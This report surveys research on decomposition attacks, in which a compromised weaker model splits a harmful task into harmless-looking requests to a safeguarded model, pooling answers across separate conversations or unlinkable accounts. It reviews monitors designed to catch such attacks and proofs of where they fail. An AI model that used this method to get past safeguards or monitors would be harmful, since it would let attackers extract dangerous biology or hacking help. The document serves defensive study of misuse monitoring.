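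The companies already consider other developers' models, but mostly as a reason their own might add less risk. Google DeepMind reasons that if a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already public, releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as the argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. When that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

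This reasoning is sound for models that can replace each other, since the safeguarded tutor adds little when the weaker model does almost as well alone as the pair does. But releasing a weaker model that needs help raises the tutor's marginal risk from 0 to 35 points.

A reviewer who followed these rules literally would also leave out the compromised model in most pairs, because it is usually well below the capability level the rules cover. OpenAI's review of existing risk covers other companies' models that have crossed its danger thresholds, and Google DeepMind's example is a public model at the same capability level as its own.

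### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI's worst-case study of August 2025 measured the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss as an open-weight model. OpenAI simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. It removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and hacking, and compared the result with models that people could already use.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. If anything, the comparison exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because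 the researchers gave only gpt-oss the harmful training.

The study does not test gpt-oss as the compromised half of a pair. For that, the relevant difference would be

(gpt-oss with a target model's help) − (the best earlier open-weight model with the same help)

Comparing how the models perform alone cannot supply this figure, because the Microsoft experiments showed that models that do equally well alone can gain different amounts from the same help. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists combining gpt-oss with other language models among the methods that might have raised gpt-oss's scores.

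Comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests assumes that attackers can already extract all of o3's ability in biology through jailbreaks or harmless questions. If o3's safeguards block some of that ability in practice, the comparison overstates the existing risk and understates how much gpt-oss adds to it. This problem hardly affects the hacking tests, where the researchers used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

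The researchers also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release raises the risk sharply. For example, ten releases that each add 2 points add 20 in total, yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Safeguarded models can also raise the risk gradually if each new one gives slightly better harmless answers.

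### Which pairs to test, and who would test them again

Ten services and 20 open-weight models make 10 × 20 = 200 pairs. One new open-weight model adds 10 pairs, and one new service adds 20. An attacker can also combine two services with one open-weight model, which adds 45 × 20 = 900 combinations. Twenty is a low figure, since 10a Labs counted 3,471 models with their refusals removed. With 10 services, those models would form 34,710 pairs, though many would probably perform similarly.

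Nobody could test all of these pairs properly. Jones and colleagues used 300 cases per pair for planted security flaws, and at that rate 200 pairs would require 60,000 programs for a single type of task. Software can check the results of a hacking exercise, but experts have to judge the results in biology.

The experiments suggest that developers could test fewer pairs of models. Switching between strong target models of the same period usually changed the results much less than switching between compromised models. A provider could therefore test its own model with, say, the three most capable open-weight models, for a total of 30 pairs across 10 services. Testers would first have to remove the open-weight models' refusals, since remaining refusals held down the scores of the smaller Llama models in 2024. They should also choose models from different developers, because a model's score alone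 is a poor guide to how well it uses help from another model.

Such a short list can leave out useful partners. Jones and colleagues recommend testing with a broad range of models, because even a less capable partner can help. In their script task, Claude 3 Haiku succeeded more often when paired with Mixtral, which they rank below it, than when it handled all the parts itself. A list of three general-purpose models would also leave out a small model with an unusual speciality, so testers might reserve one place for a specialist model in the relevant field.

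The simplest approach is for whoever releases a model to test the new model pairs that the release makes possible. The developer of an open-weight model has to do this before release, because copies can't be recalled afterwards. But that developer has only ordinary access to other companies' models, so it can't find out what they would do without safeguards. A provider can test its own model without safeguards and can tighten them later, but it usually can't examine a competitor's open-weight model until everyone else can. It would therefore be sensible for the open-weight developer to test before release and for each provider to test soon after.

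The later test would fit well in Anthropic's regular risk reports, because they cover models already in service as well as new ones. Even then, a new pair of models could go untested for up to six months. A provider may also be reluctant to publish a result in which its own model behaved as intended and a competitor's model did the harmful part.

### The textbook objection

One might object that harmless help is no different from a textbook. The student's weaker model can also read library books about the poet. If the essay passes because of one of those books, nobody blames the library, so it seems unfair to blame the tutor for giving the same explanation. In practice, a provider that had to answer for every use of correct information could hardly offer a general-purpose model.

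Jones and colleagues accept part of this. They note that a model that is only good at explaining things might still enable misuse by simplifying complicated material enough for a weak model to use. The same ability also helps people repair faulty software and notice attacks, so they want release decisions to weigh the benefits as well as the risks. OpenAI applies a related idea in its framework by tracking only "net new" dangers, meaning harm that people could not already cause at the same scale or cost with existing tools.

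Whether the target model adds more than a textbook is a question that an experiment can answer. A fair test gives the same compromised model search and books but no target model, and then adds the target model. With invented figures for the essay:

| Help available to the weaker model | Passing essays (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Search and books | 25% |
| Search, books and the tutor | 40% |

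The tutor adds 40 − 25 = 15 points. Comparing against the weaker model with no help would give 35 points. The objection would be almost entirely right if search and books alone had produced 39%, and almost entirely wrong if they had produced 6%.

The compromised model needs the same software, time and number of attempts with and without the target model. The software-only and assisted conditions in the Microsoft study provide this comparison if the software includes search and books. A second copy of the compromised model should also use the books to answer the questions. Otherwise, the benefit of simply having a second model could be mistaken for the benefit of having the target model. The search tool must not return answers written by a strong AI model, because the baseline would then include some of the help being tested. It must not return published solutions to the test tasks either.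 To prevent this in their hacking experiments, OpenAI's researchers had o3 list the websites that held solutions, then blocked those sites.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* suggests that web search could replace more of a target model's help in some fields than in others. The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking did not try to browse the web in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Search would therefore probably replace little of a target model's help with hacking exercises, although a different model might have searched better. In biology, browsing accounted for much of the improvement, so a test without it could credit the target model with much help that the web already offers. The textbook control that Kaunismaa and colleagues ran in chemistry does not show how much search could replace, because they trained their models on the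 books instead of letting them look things up.

The objection is a good reason to insist on the right baseline, but not to exempt harmless help from testing. Even if the tutor contributed 15 points, that would not prove it should stop explaining poems, because honest students would lose that help. A provider can also look for a pattern in all the questions put to its model, whereas a textbook publisher never learns which pages a reader consults or in what order.

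## Trials of monitors that read several requests together

Even a provider that sees every request to its model needs a monitor that can pick out the few suspicious sequences of requests without blocking many honest users. Brown and colleagues published a benchmark for this problem in June 2025 and have since revised it. It measures uplift and how easily a monitor can recognise the attacker's requests.

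A stateless monitor judges each request by itself. In the essay example, it would find nothing wrong with a question about the last stanza. A stateful monitor also takes earlier requests into account, so it might detect that one student has asked about every point on the school's marking sheet within an hour. How much it detects depends on how much it can read. Some of the monitors tested so far read one conversation, others read everything from one account, and one compared requests from many accounts.

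### Questions that neither model answers alone

Brown and colleagues built the benchmark by having GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them harder and more harmful. To apply their three conditions, they kept only questions on which several willing strong models agreed, which a version of Claude Sonnet refused, and which two weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates met all three conditions, which left 50 biology questions.

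As the compromised model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, split each question and chose the final answer. With GPT-5 as the target model, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 asked directly | 1.3% |
| Best of four jailbreak methods | 18.7% |
| Decomposition, with Qwen2.5-7B choosing the answer | 50.6% |

The example questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5 scored far less when asked directly because a refusal earns nothing. Because guesses are sometimes right, the pair's score of 50.6% overstates the share of questions it could answer without guessing. If that share is k and the pair guessed the rest, its score would be k + (1 − k)/4, so 50.6% gives k = 34%.

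The benchmark also includes a control that the Microsoft study lacked, in which Qwen2.5-7B answered the parts itself and scored between 28% and 33%. Using GPT-5's answers instead therefore raised the score by roughly 20 points.

Decomposition clearly beat jailbreaks on only two of the seven target models, GPT-5 and o3. It was about level with them on GPT-4o and the two versions of Claude Sonnet, and did worse on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. This gives some support to Russinovich and colleagues' expectation that better safeguards will make decomposition relatively more attractive. But GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so its safeguards still had an effect on them.

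The uplift also shrinks quickly as the compromised model improves. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while the newer Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without that help. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much a target model adds today, but it can still test monitors, because they have to recognise the same kind of request whether or not the answer is useful.

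### Judging single requests

Brown and colleagues gave a detector one request at a time. Some came from splitting the refused questions, and others from splitting questions in the original test, which target models almost never refuse. The detector scored each request for how harmful it seemed.

They report the results as *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

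The detector was Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta released for screening requests:

| Stateless detector | AUC on questions for fragments | AUC on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3 trained on examples | 0.76 | 0.89 |

As released, the detector was only slightly better than guessing at recognising questions that asked for fragments. Training improved it, but the training examples came from the same source as the test requests, which favoured the defender. A real provider would have to detect new attackers using examples from earlier ones. Even with this advantage, the trained detector put about one pair in four in the wrong order.

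AUC also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. A detector with an AUC of 0.89 may look good in a test where half of the requests are harmful, yet produce mostly false alarms on a service where only one request in 100,000 is harmful.

### Reading one account's history

The stateful version keeps a buffer for each account of up to 30 requests that the trained detector found most suspicious. This works better than keeping the latest requests when the few that matter are far apart in a long history. When a new request arrives, the service uses a language model to assess from the buffer whether the user seems to be pursuing something harmful. If so, it refuses that user's further requests.

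Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. Reading the buffer raised the trained Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a much larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The history evidently helps more when the model can identify what several requests have in common. Using it requires only one more model call per request and a little storage per account.

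Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as harmful requests become a smaller share of a user's traffic. The buffer kept much higher precision than the stateless detector, but when set to catch 90% of the attacks, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. The study's table lists the remaining 81% to 87% as a "false positive rate". That term normally means the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, but the table's figure always equals one minus the precision, so it must be the share of flags that are false.

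These detection results apply well to the paired pattern because Qwen2.5-7B assembled the answers and the monitor saw only the questions sent to the target model, as a real provider would. The main assumption is that all the questions come from one account.

### Reading one conversation

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a monitor that judges, after each new request in a conversation, whether the requests so far together serve a harmful goal. They also built a dataset of harmful tasks for AI agents, split into requests that seem harmless, and had people check the splits.

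Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reused 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences from this dataset. The harmful ones had between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its actions. The main results, with Gemma 4 also acting as the monitor and with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations, were:

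| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Attacks caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging only the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed attacks from 21.6% to 4.4%. The last column counts a flag only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than when the agent completes the goal. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early flag prevents the harm, but it is based on little evidence. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found one case where nothing harmful had happened. The second monitor's timing score is low partly because it often flagged the user's message just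 before the agent's first harmful step, which technically counts as too early.

The stateless monitor did far better here than in the biology benchmark, with an AUC of 0.904 against 0.60. The monitors and tasks differ, but a likely reason is that the agent in these conversations carries out the harmful task itself. Some of its individual messages are openly harmful, so a stateless monitor can catch them.

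When a compromised model does the assembling, the provider never sees those messages. The 95.6% should therefore not apply, although reading requests together probably still helps. If the harmful step happens on somebody's own computer, the provider sees only the preparatory requests, so a flag that the study counts as too early may be the only one possible.

Refusals cause further false alarms. Pramod and colleagues altered the harmful conversations so that the agent refuses at the point where it would have done something harmful. With most of the models they tried as monitors, the version of the monitor that judges the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. They count these flags as errors because no harm followed, but for a provider looking for patterns over time, a refused request can be useful evidence about what the user wants.

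The sequential monitor also needs more computation, because it runs on every message and rereads all the earlier ones. In a conversation of n equally long messages, it reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 messages in total. For 70 messages the total is 2,485, about 35 times as many as a stateless monitor reads, unless the software can reuse its earlier work. A 10% false alarm rate is also high for a service with many users. A provider would probably have to make the monitor flag fewer conversations, and it would then miss more attacks.

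In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Talokar, Tarun and colleagues tested how much of a harmful task an agent will carry out within one conversation, and scored the result out of 100. Their system, STING, simulates a user who pursues the task step by step. It covers 44 tasks, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.0 when given the whole task in one prompt and 32.3 over a conversation, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rose from 35.1 to 72.7. Part of the increase may come from repeated attempts, because the conversation score is the best of up to ten plans, while the single prompt apparently had one try.

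Talokar and colleagues did not test a stateful monitor, but they did try three simple defences on Qwen3-Next. The table gives the relative change in the score for tasks in English:

| Defence | What it acts on | Harmful tasks | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | User's messages | −3.8% | −1.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | User's messages and agent's replies | −12.5% | 0% |
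| Safety instruction | The agent, which has the whole conversation | −38.9% | −5.7% |

The instruction worked best, though it slightly reduced performance on harmless tasks. Seeing the whole conversation may have helped the agent, but the comparison does not isolate this effect, because Prompt Guard is designed to detect signs of jailbreaks rather than harmful aims, and an instruction can also make an agent more careful with single requests.

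None of these figures applies directly to a second model that asks each question in a new conversation. The Microsoft experiments used that setup, and a similar instruction did not stop the target models from helping.

### Parts that look harmless one at a time

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and messaging. They designed the tasks to be divisible from the start, and GPT-4o split each one into six parts on average. They gave the agent one part at a time and cleared its memory in between, so only the changes it had made to files and records connected the parts.

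They tested seven agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The results for six of them fall into these ranges:

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Agent completed the task | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |

The seventh agent, based on the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B, seldom refused even whole tasks, and its completion rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0% when the tasks were split. A split task counts as refused if the agent refuses any part of it. Most failures on split tasks were the agent's mistakes rather than refusals. To check that the tasks were hard enough, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none.

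Kothamasu and colleagues also gave each part by itself to three stateless classifiers, which labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts harmless. If each of six parts has an independent 3% chance of being flagged, a classifier flags at least one part in about 17% of tasks (1 − 0.97⁶). People who labelled 150 of the parts agreed with the classifiers on 95% to 99% of them, so the individual parts look harmless to people too.

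This finding also applies to the paired pattern, because it depends only on what each request contains. The completion rates cannot be applied to that pattern, because one safeguarded agent performed every step and the parts were combined in a shared workspace, where its operator could inspect the altered records.

DecompBench did not include a stateful monitor or harmless tasks for measuring false alarms. The running times it reports are for the benchmark itself, about 15 hours per model for the whole tasks and 36 hours for the split ones.

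### Comparing requests from several accounts

An attacker who uses several accounts leaves only part of the evidence in each. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), the value of a stateful monitor depends on how many of the interactions it has access to. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests across accounts. Davis Brown also led the work on the biology benchmark.

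The attack closely resembles the paired pattern. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b receives a hacking task from Cybench or BountyBench, gives narrow parts of it to separate agents running GPT-5.2, and combines the results. The monitor sees only the GPT-5.2 side. On a difficult selection of Cybench tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 36.7% to 40.0% with these agents. The two setups also used different software, so GPT-5.2 may not account for all of the improvement.

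The standard monitor used for comparison read each agent's full conversation but nothing from other accounts. It caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

The new monitor works in four steps:

1. The standard monitor gives the new request a suspicion score.
2. Software turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its content, and looks for the group of earlier requests with the most similar content. If none is similar enough, the request starts a new group.
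3. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, the software gathers the most suspicious ones.
4. A language model reads them together with the new request and decides whether to refuse it.

The monitor links requests by their similarity, so it can connect two accounts without identifying them as the same person's. It also compares each new request with groups of earlier conversations instead of with every conversation. If 27,200 conversations fell into 500 groups, for example, a new request would need only 500 comparisons. Most requests never reach the last step, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of the traffic.

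Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. A long attack gives the monitor many chances to do this, which is probably why the standard monitor does better here than the earlier 20%. An attack may continue after a refusal, so this measure may overstate how many attacks the monitor stops.

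The monitor that reads across accounts was better in both settings, but not by a wide margin. The study reports that its lead narrows when there is a very large amount of harmless traffic. The benefit was clearer in a looser setting. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 85.0% of the attacks while refusing 4.30% of the harmless conversations. The standard monitor refused 9.01% to catch as many attacks.

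The researchers also claim that the new monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. In the slowest cases, it needed 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of the attacks. The researchers counted a missed attack at its full length, so part of this difference comes from the standard monitor missing more attacks.

These results apply to the paired pattern better than those of any other trial here, because a weaker model assembled the parts where the monitor could not observe it. However, the test policy forbade all hacking exercises, which real providers often allow, so the trial provides little evidence of how the monitor would treat security students. The monitor also relies on similarities between the parts of a task, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence. Two months of deliberate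 attacks on the monitor showed that it also catches ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse similar attempts in different accounts.

False alarms limit what a provider can do with the flags. One of the test streams had 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations. Refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones would stop about 400, so even if the monitor had flagged all 272 harmful conversations, only about 40% of its flags would have been correct. Attacks are probably much rarer than one in 100 on a real service, which would make that share smaller. With the same 1.47% false alarm rate, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. That may be tolerable if a flag means one refused request or a closer look at the account, but not if it means an automatic ban.

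## Proofs of what a provider can and cannot infer from requests

A monitor may miss an attack because it is weak or because the requests do not contain the information it would need. Trials alone cannot show which is the case. Several mathematical results address this question, though each relies on assumptions that a real service may not meet.

### Why filtering by meaning cannot ensure safety

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter as a function that passes permitted texts and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A filter can easily check for banned words, but judging meaning is harder. For computer programs, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program has a given kind of behaviour. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly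 apply to real computers. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result for AI agents. With limits on memory and running time, an algorithm can decide whether an agent is safe, but the general problem is too hard to solve in practice.

The argument that matters most for paired models does not depend on Rice's theorem. Suppose a restricted text w consists of pieces e₁ to eₙ, arranged according to a structure S:

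w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

If someone requests each piece in a separate conversation, the filter can only check whether that piece belongs to P. Every piece may belong to P even though w does not. In the essay example, the pieces are the tutor's explanations and S is the plan of the essay.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that this attack requires someone who knows S and can ask for the right pieces. A dictionary contains every word of an essay, but only someone who could already write the essay would know how to arrange them. In the paired pattern, the compromised model supplies the structure, and in the experiments its skill limited the result. Approving every answer in advance and checking all the combinations would be impractical for a provider, because just 1,000 approved answers form about 8 trillion sets of five.

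*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves, with an example of three capabilities, that combining safe agents can produce an unsafe system. One agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and anyone with both can reach a forbidden capability f, so each agent passes a safety check alone but the two together fail. Spera describes the example as deliberately minimal and notes that logicians and security researchers have long known of similar cases. In 42.6% of the 900 recorded runs of multi-tool tasks that Spera examined, at least one step needed several earlier results at once. The proof does not settle whether a provider could notice someone combining safe agents in this way.

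### Measuring harm as information gained

A filter treats each answer as either permitted or forbidden. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much closer the answers bring an adversary to a forbidden one. Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary's model gives to the correct forbidden answer before it consults the target model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

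L = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

Suppose the weaker model must choose between four readings of a poem, and only one would earn a pass. It initially assigns the right reading a probability of 25%, which rises to 80% after the tutor's explanations. The leakage is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.25) = 0.93.

The factor p₁ keeps the score low when a belief remains negligible. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so the logarithm is 2.20 in each case. Multiplying by p₁ gives 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The measure can still mislead, because it reflects how much the adversary has learned better than how capable the adversary has become. A rise from 1% to 50% scores 1.96, more than twice the essay example, although the model would then be right only half the time.

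Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B was the target model, and two smaller models each served as the adversary in separate tests. With Mistral 7B, decomposition leaked 0.95 on average in biology, against 0.43 for an automated jailbreak method. Starting from a belief of 25%, these figures would correspond to final beliefs of about 81% and 55%. Decomposition also leaked more in the other three comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance.

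Suppose that a provider can guarantee an average leakage of at most ε for any single answer, whatever the adversary asks and already believes. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for k answers given in separate conversations:

total leakage ≤ kε + (a term for how the answers depend on each other)

With ε = 0.05 and ten answers (k = 10), kε is 0.5. The extra term is zero if the answers are independent once the forbidden answer is fixed, but it can also be large, so a limit on what each answer leaks does not always limit what several answers leak together. For example, suppose a safe's one-digit code is the last digit of the sum of two random digits. Either digit alone leaks nothing, because all ten codes remain equally likely. Knowing both digits raises the probability assigned to the right code from 10% to 100%, a leakage of ln(10) = 2.30.

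To keep within ε, the provider could sometimes return a blank. If the most revealing answer leaks L_max on average, the provider gives the real answer with probability

t = ε / L_max

and a blank otherwise. With ε = 0.05 and L_max = 0.93, t is 5.4%. An honest student would then get about one answer in 19, because the provider applies the same odds to everyone who asks such questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that other defences with the same guarantee face a similar trade-off. The model can remain very useful to honest people only if what they want to know has little to do with the forbidden answer, or if its replies steer an adversary towards permitted conclusions. A tutor could explain other poems freely, but not the set poem.

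No provider could calculate these quantities for a real service, because it would need to know every possible adversary's starting beliefs. The amount that leaks also depends on what the service displays. For other kinds of attack, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that showing a model's reasoning reduced the number of queries an attack needed from about a thousand to a few dozen. The proof also requires k, the total number of answers one adversary receives. A provider can count the answers it sends to an account, but one person may have several.

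### Linked requests and pooled answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, published in August 2026 by Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, centres on this gap between accounts and people. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example by account, timing or network route. An *access coalition*, which the provider cannot see, is a party that can put all the answers it receives into one store.

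Coalitions and groups often differ. A student with three unconnected accounts is one coalition but three groups, while a class that shares a school account is one group but may contain thirty coalitions. Whether the answers can be combined into an essay depends on the coalition. A monitor that can read a coalition's whole history could stop the attack, but it may not be able to tell from the accounts which requests belong to that history.

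The central proof compares two worlds in which the provider sees exactly the same thing. Three accounts each ask the tutor one question, and a passing essay needs all three answers:

| Question to the tutor | Account | Who gets the answer, world 1 | Who gets the answer, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the poet write the poem? | A | Xenia | Xenia |
| What did this word mean then? | B | Xenia | Yusuf |
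| Why does the tone change? | C | Xenia | Zoe |

In world 1, Xenia has the weaker model and pools the answers. In world 2, three students each want to know one thing. The requests have the same wording, order, timing and account details in both worlds.

Any rule that allows or blocks requests based on what the provider has seen so far makes the same decisions in both worlds, provided that any random numbers it uses are the same in both. When the first question arrives, the rule has the same information in each world, so it makes the same decision. When the second arrives, the first question, the decision on it and the new question are all the same, so the rule again makes the same decision. The same reasoning applies to the third.

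If the rule allows all three questions, it fails to stop Xenia in world 1. If it blocks one, it stops her but also denies an honest student an answer in world 2. No rule based only on the requests can block a question in world 1 while allowing all three in world 2.

Sun and colleagues assume the defender has unlimited computing power, a complete history of requests and, optionally, a perfect list of what every request would provide. The proof still holds, and it also covers anything the provider computes from the requests, such as summaries, draft answers or the target model's internal activity. A better monitor can extract more from the record, but the record is the same whether Xenia or Zoe receives the third answer.

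The proof does not show that the two worlds are equally likely. A provider might know from past investigations that three such accounts usually belong to one person, and could then reasonably block the third question. But it would have learned this from the investigations, not from the requests.

### The price of blocking in the dark

A provider that cannot tell the worlds apart can still block some requests at random and accept the harm to honest users. Sun and colleagues calculate how to do this with the least harm, assuming that the attacker gets one try per fragment and that the provider can see no difference between the attacker's request and honest requests for the same thing, which they call *matched controls*.

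Suppose that 4 honest students ask about the date of the poem, 10 about the word and 20 about the tone. Blocking any one of the three fragments ruins the attack, so the provider should choose the date, which the fewest honest students need. If it blocks every request about the date with probability 50%, it stops half of the attacks and turns away 2 honest students on average. The lowest success rate it can impose on the attacker is

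max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the average number of matched requests that the provider blocks, and D is the number of matched requests for the least popular fragment, here 4. For several tasks with no fragments in common, D is the sum of these numbers, and the formula gives the success rate on the worst-protected task.

A limit of 1% on wrongful blocks makes this defence very weak. The example has 34 matched requests, so the provider could block 0.34 of them on average, and the attacker would still succeed 1 − 0.34/4 = 91.5% of the time. To stop every attack, the provider would have to block 4 of the 34, or 12%.

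The researchers' own data contain 11,393 matched requests for 91 tasks. To stop every attack, a provider would have to block 1,998 of these requests (D), or 17.54%. With a 1% limit, it could block 114, and the formula gives an attack success rate of about 94%. If it instead concentrated on the tasks that require the fewest blocked requests, it could disrupt a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.23% of the matched requests, but the other tasks would remain open to attack.

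### When harmless users are recognisable

The trade-off becomes much milder if honest people who ask for the same things belong to lasting groups that the provider recognises. Suppose a school's students have asked about old vocabulary through one account for years, and an attacker asks through a new account. The provider can block the first vocabulary question from any new account. If the school sends 495 of 500 honest questions and newcomers send the other 5, this rule blocks 1% of the honest questions and stops the attack.

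In the 91-task data, this kind of rule stopped every attack while blocking about 0.80% of the matched requests when honest users came in stable groups. When every honest user also arrived through a new account, the share blocked returned to 17.54%. Sun and colleagues tried 800 random groupings between these extremes, with blocking limited to 1% of matched requests. The attacker's median success rate was 80%, with a range of 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of groupings. Repeated attempts remove the provider's advantage, because the attacker's chance of obtaining every fragment approaches 100% at any fixed low rate of wrongful blocks.

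The rule that produces this benefit also turns away honest newcomers. The researchers chose the groupings themselves, and public data do not show which grouping resembles a real service.

### The experiment with 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues invented 500 programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran everything in an isolated environment. They used nine tasks to develop the method and screened the other 491. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it when given the whole task, a compromised version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed to do it alone, and the same compromised model succeeded when given a target model's answers to fragments of the task, sent as separate requests. Both commercial models refused all 491 tasks, and 262 tasks met all three conditions. The main data set contains the 91 tasks for which every fragment had at least ten matched requests. A request counted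 as matched only if the target model's answer to it passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's fragment.

The researchers repeatedly changed which of several equivalent requests supplied the attacker, leaving everything visible to the defence the same. They set two limits. A defence could block at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks. They tuned the thresholds on separate tasks and tested all ten policies on 21 of the 91 tasks, with these results for attackers who tried once:

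| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on wording | 94.61% | 1.320% | 0% | No |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 0.498% | Yes |
| TwinGate, which compares requests across users | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Grouping monitor adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
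| Running summary read by a language model | 97.64% | 0.641% | 0.135% | Yes |
| Language model given descriptions of the forbidden tasks | 94.44% | 1.377% | 0% | No |
| Language model reading a record of what users have asked for | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching against known fragments | 93.88% | 1.419% | 0% | No |
| Perfect list of fragments, counted across all users | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | No |

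The last policy is artificial because it used the researchers' own list of what each request provides. None of the ten policies both met the limits and stopped the attacks. The best policy that met the limits let 97.64% of attacks succeed.

The perfect list, counted across all users, stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests, because it treated unrelated users as one attacker. When the researchers kept a separate count for each linkable group, it blocked no matched requests, but every attack through new accounts succeeded. A reference system that could see who pooled the answers stopped every attack and blocked no honest requests. Recognising the fragments was therefore not enough without knowing where the answers went.

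The perfect list blocked 22.35% of the matched requests, partly because it had to decide on each request as it arrived. A rule that knew the whole sequence in advance would still have had to block 17.12% of them to stop every attack.

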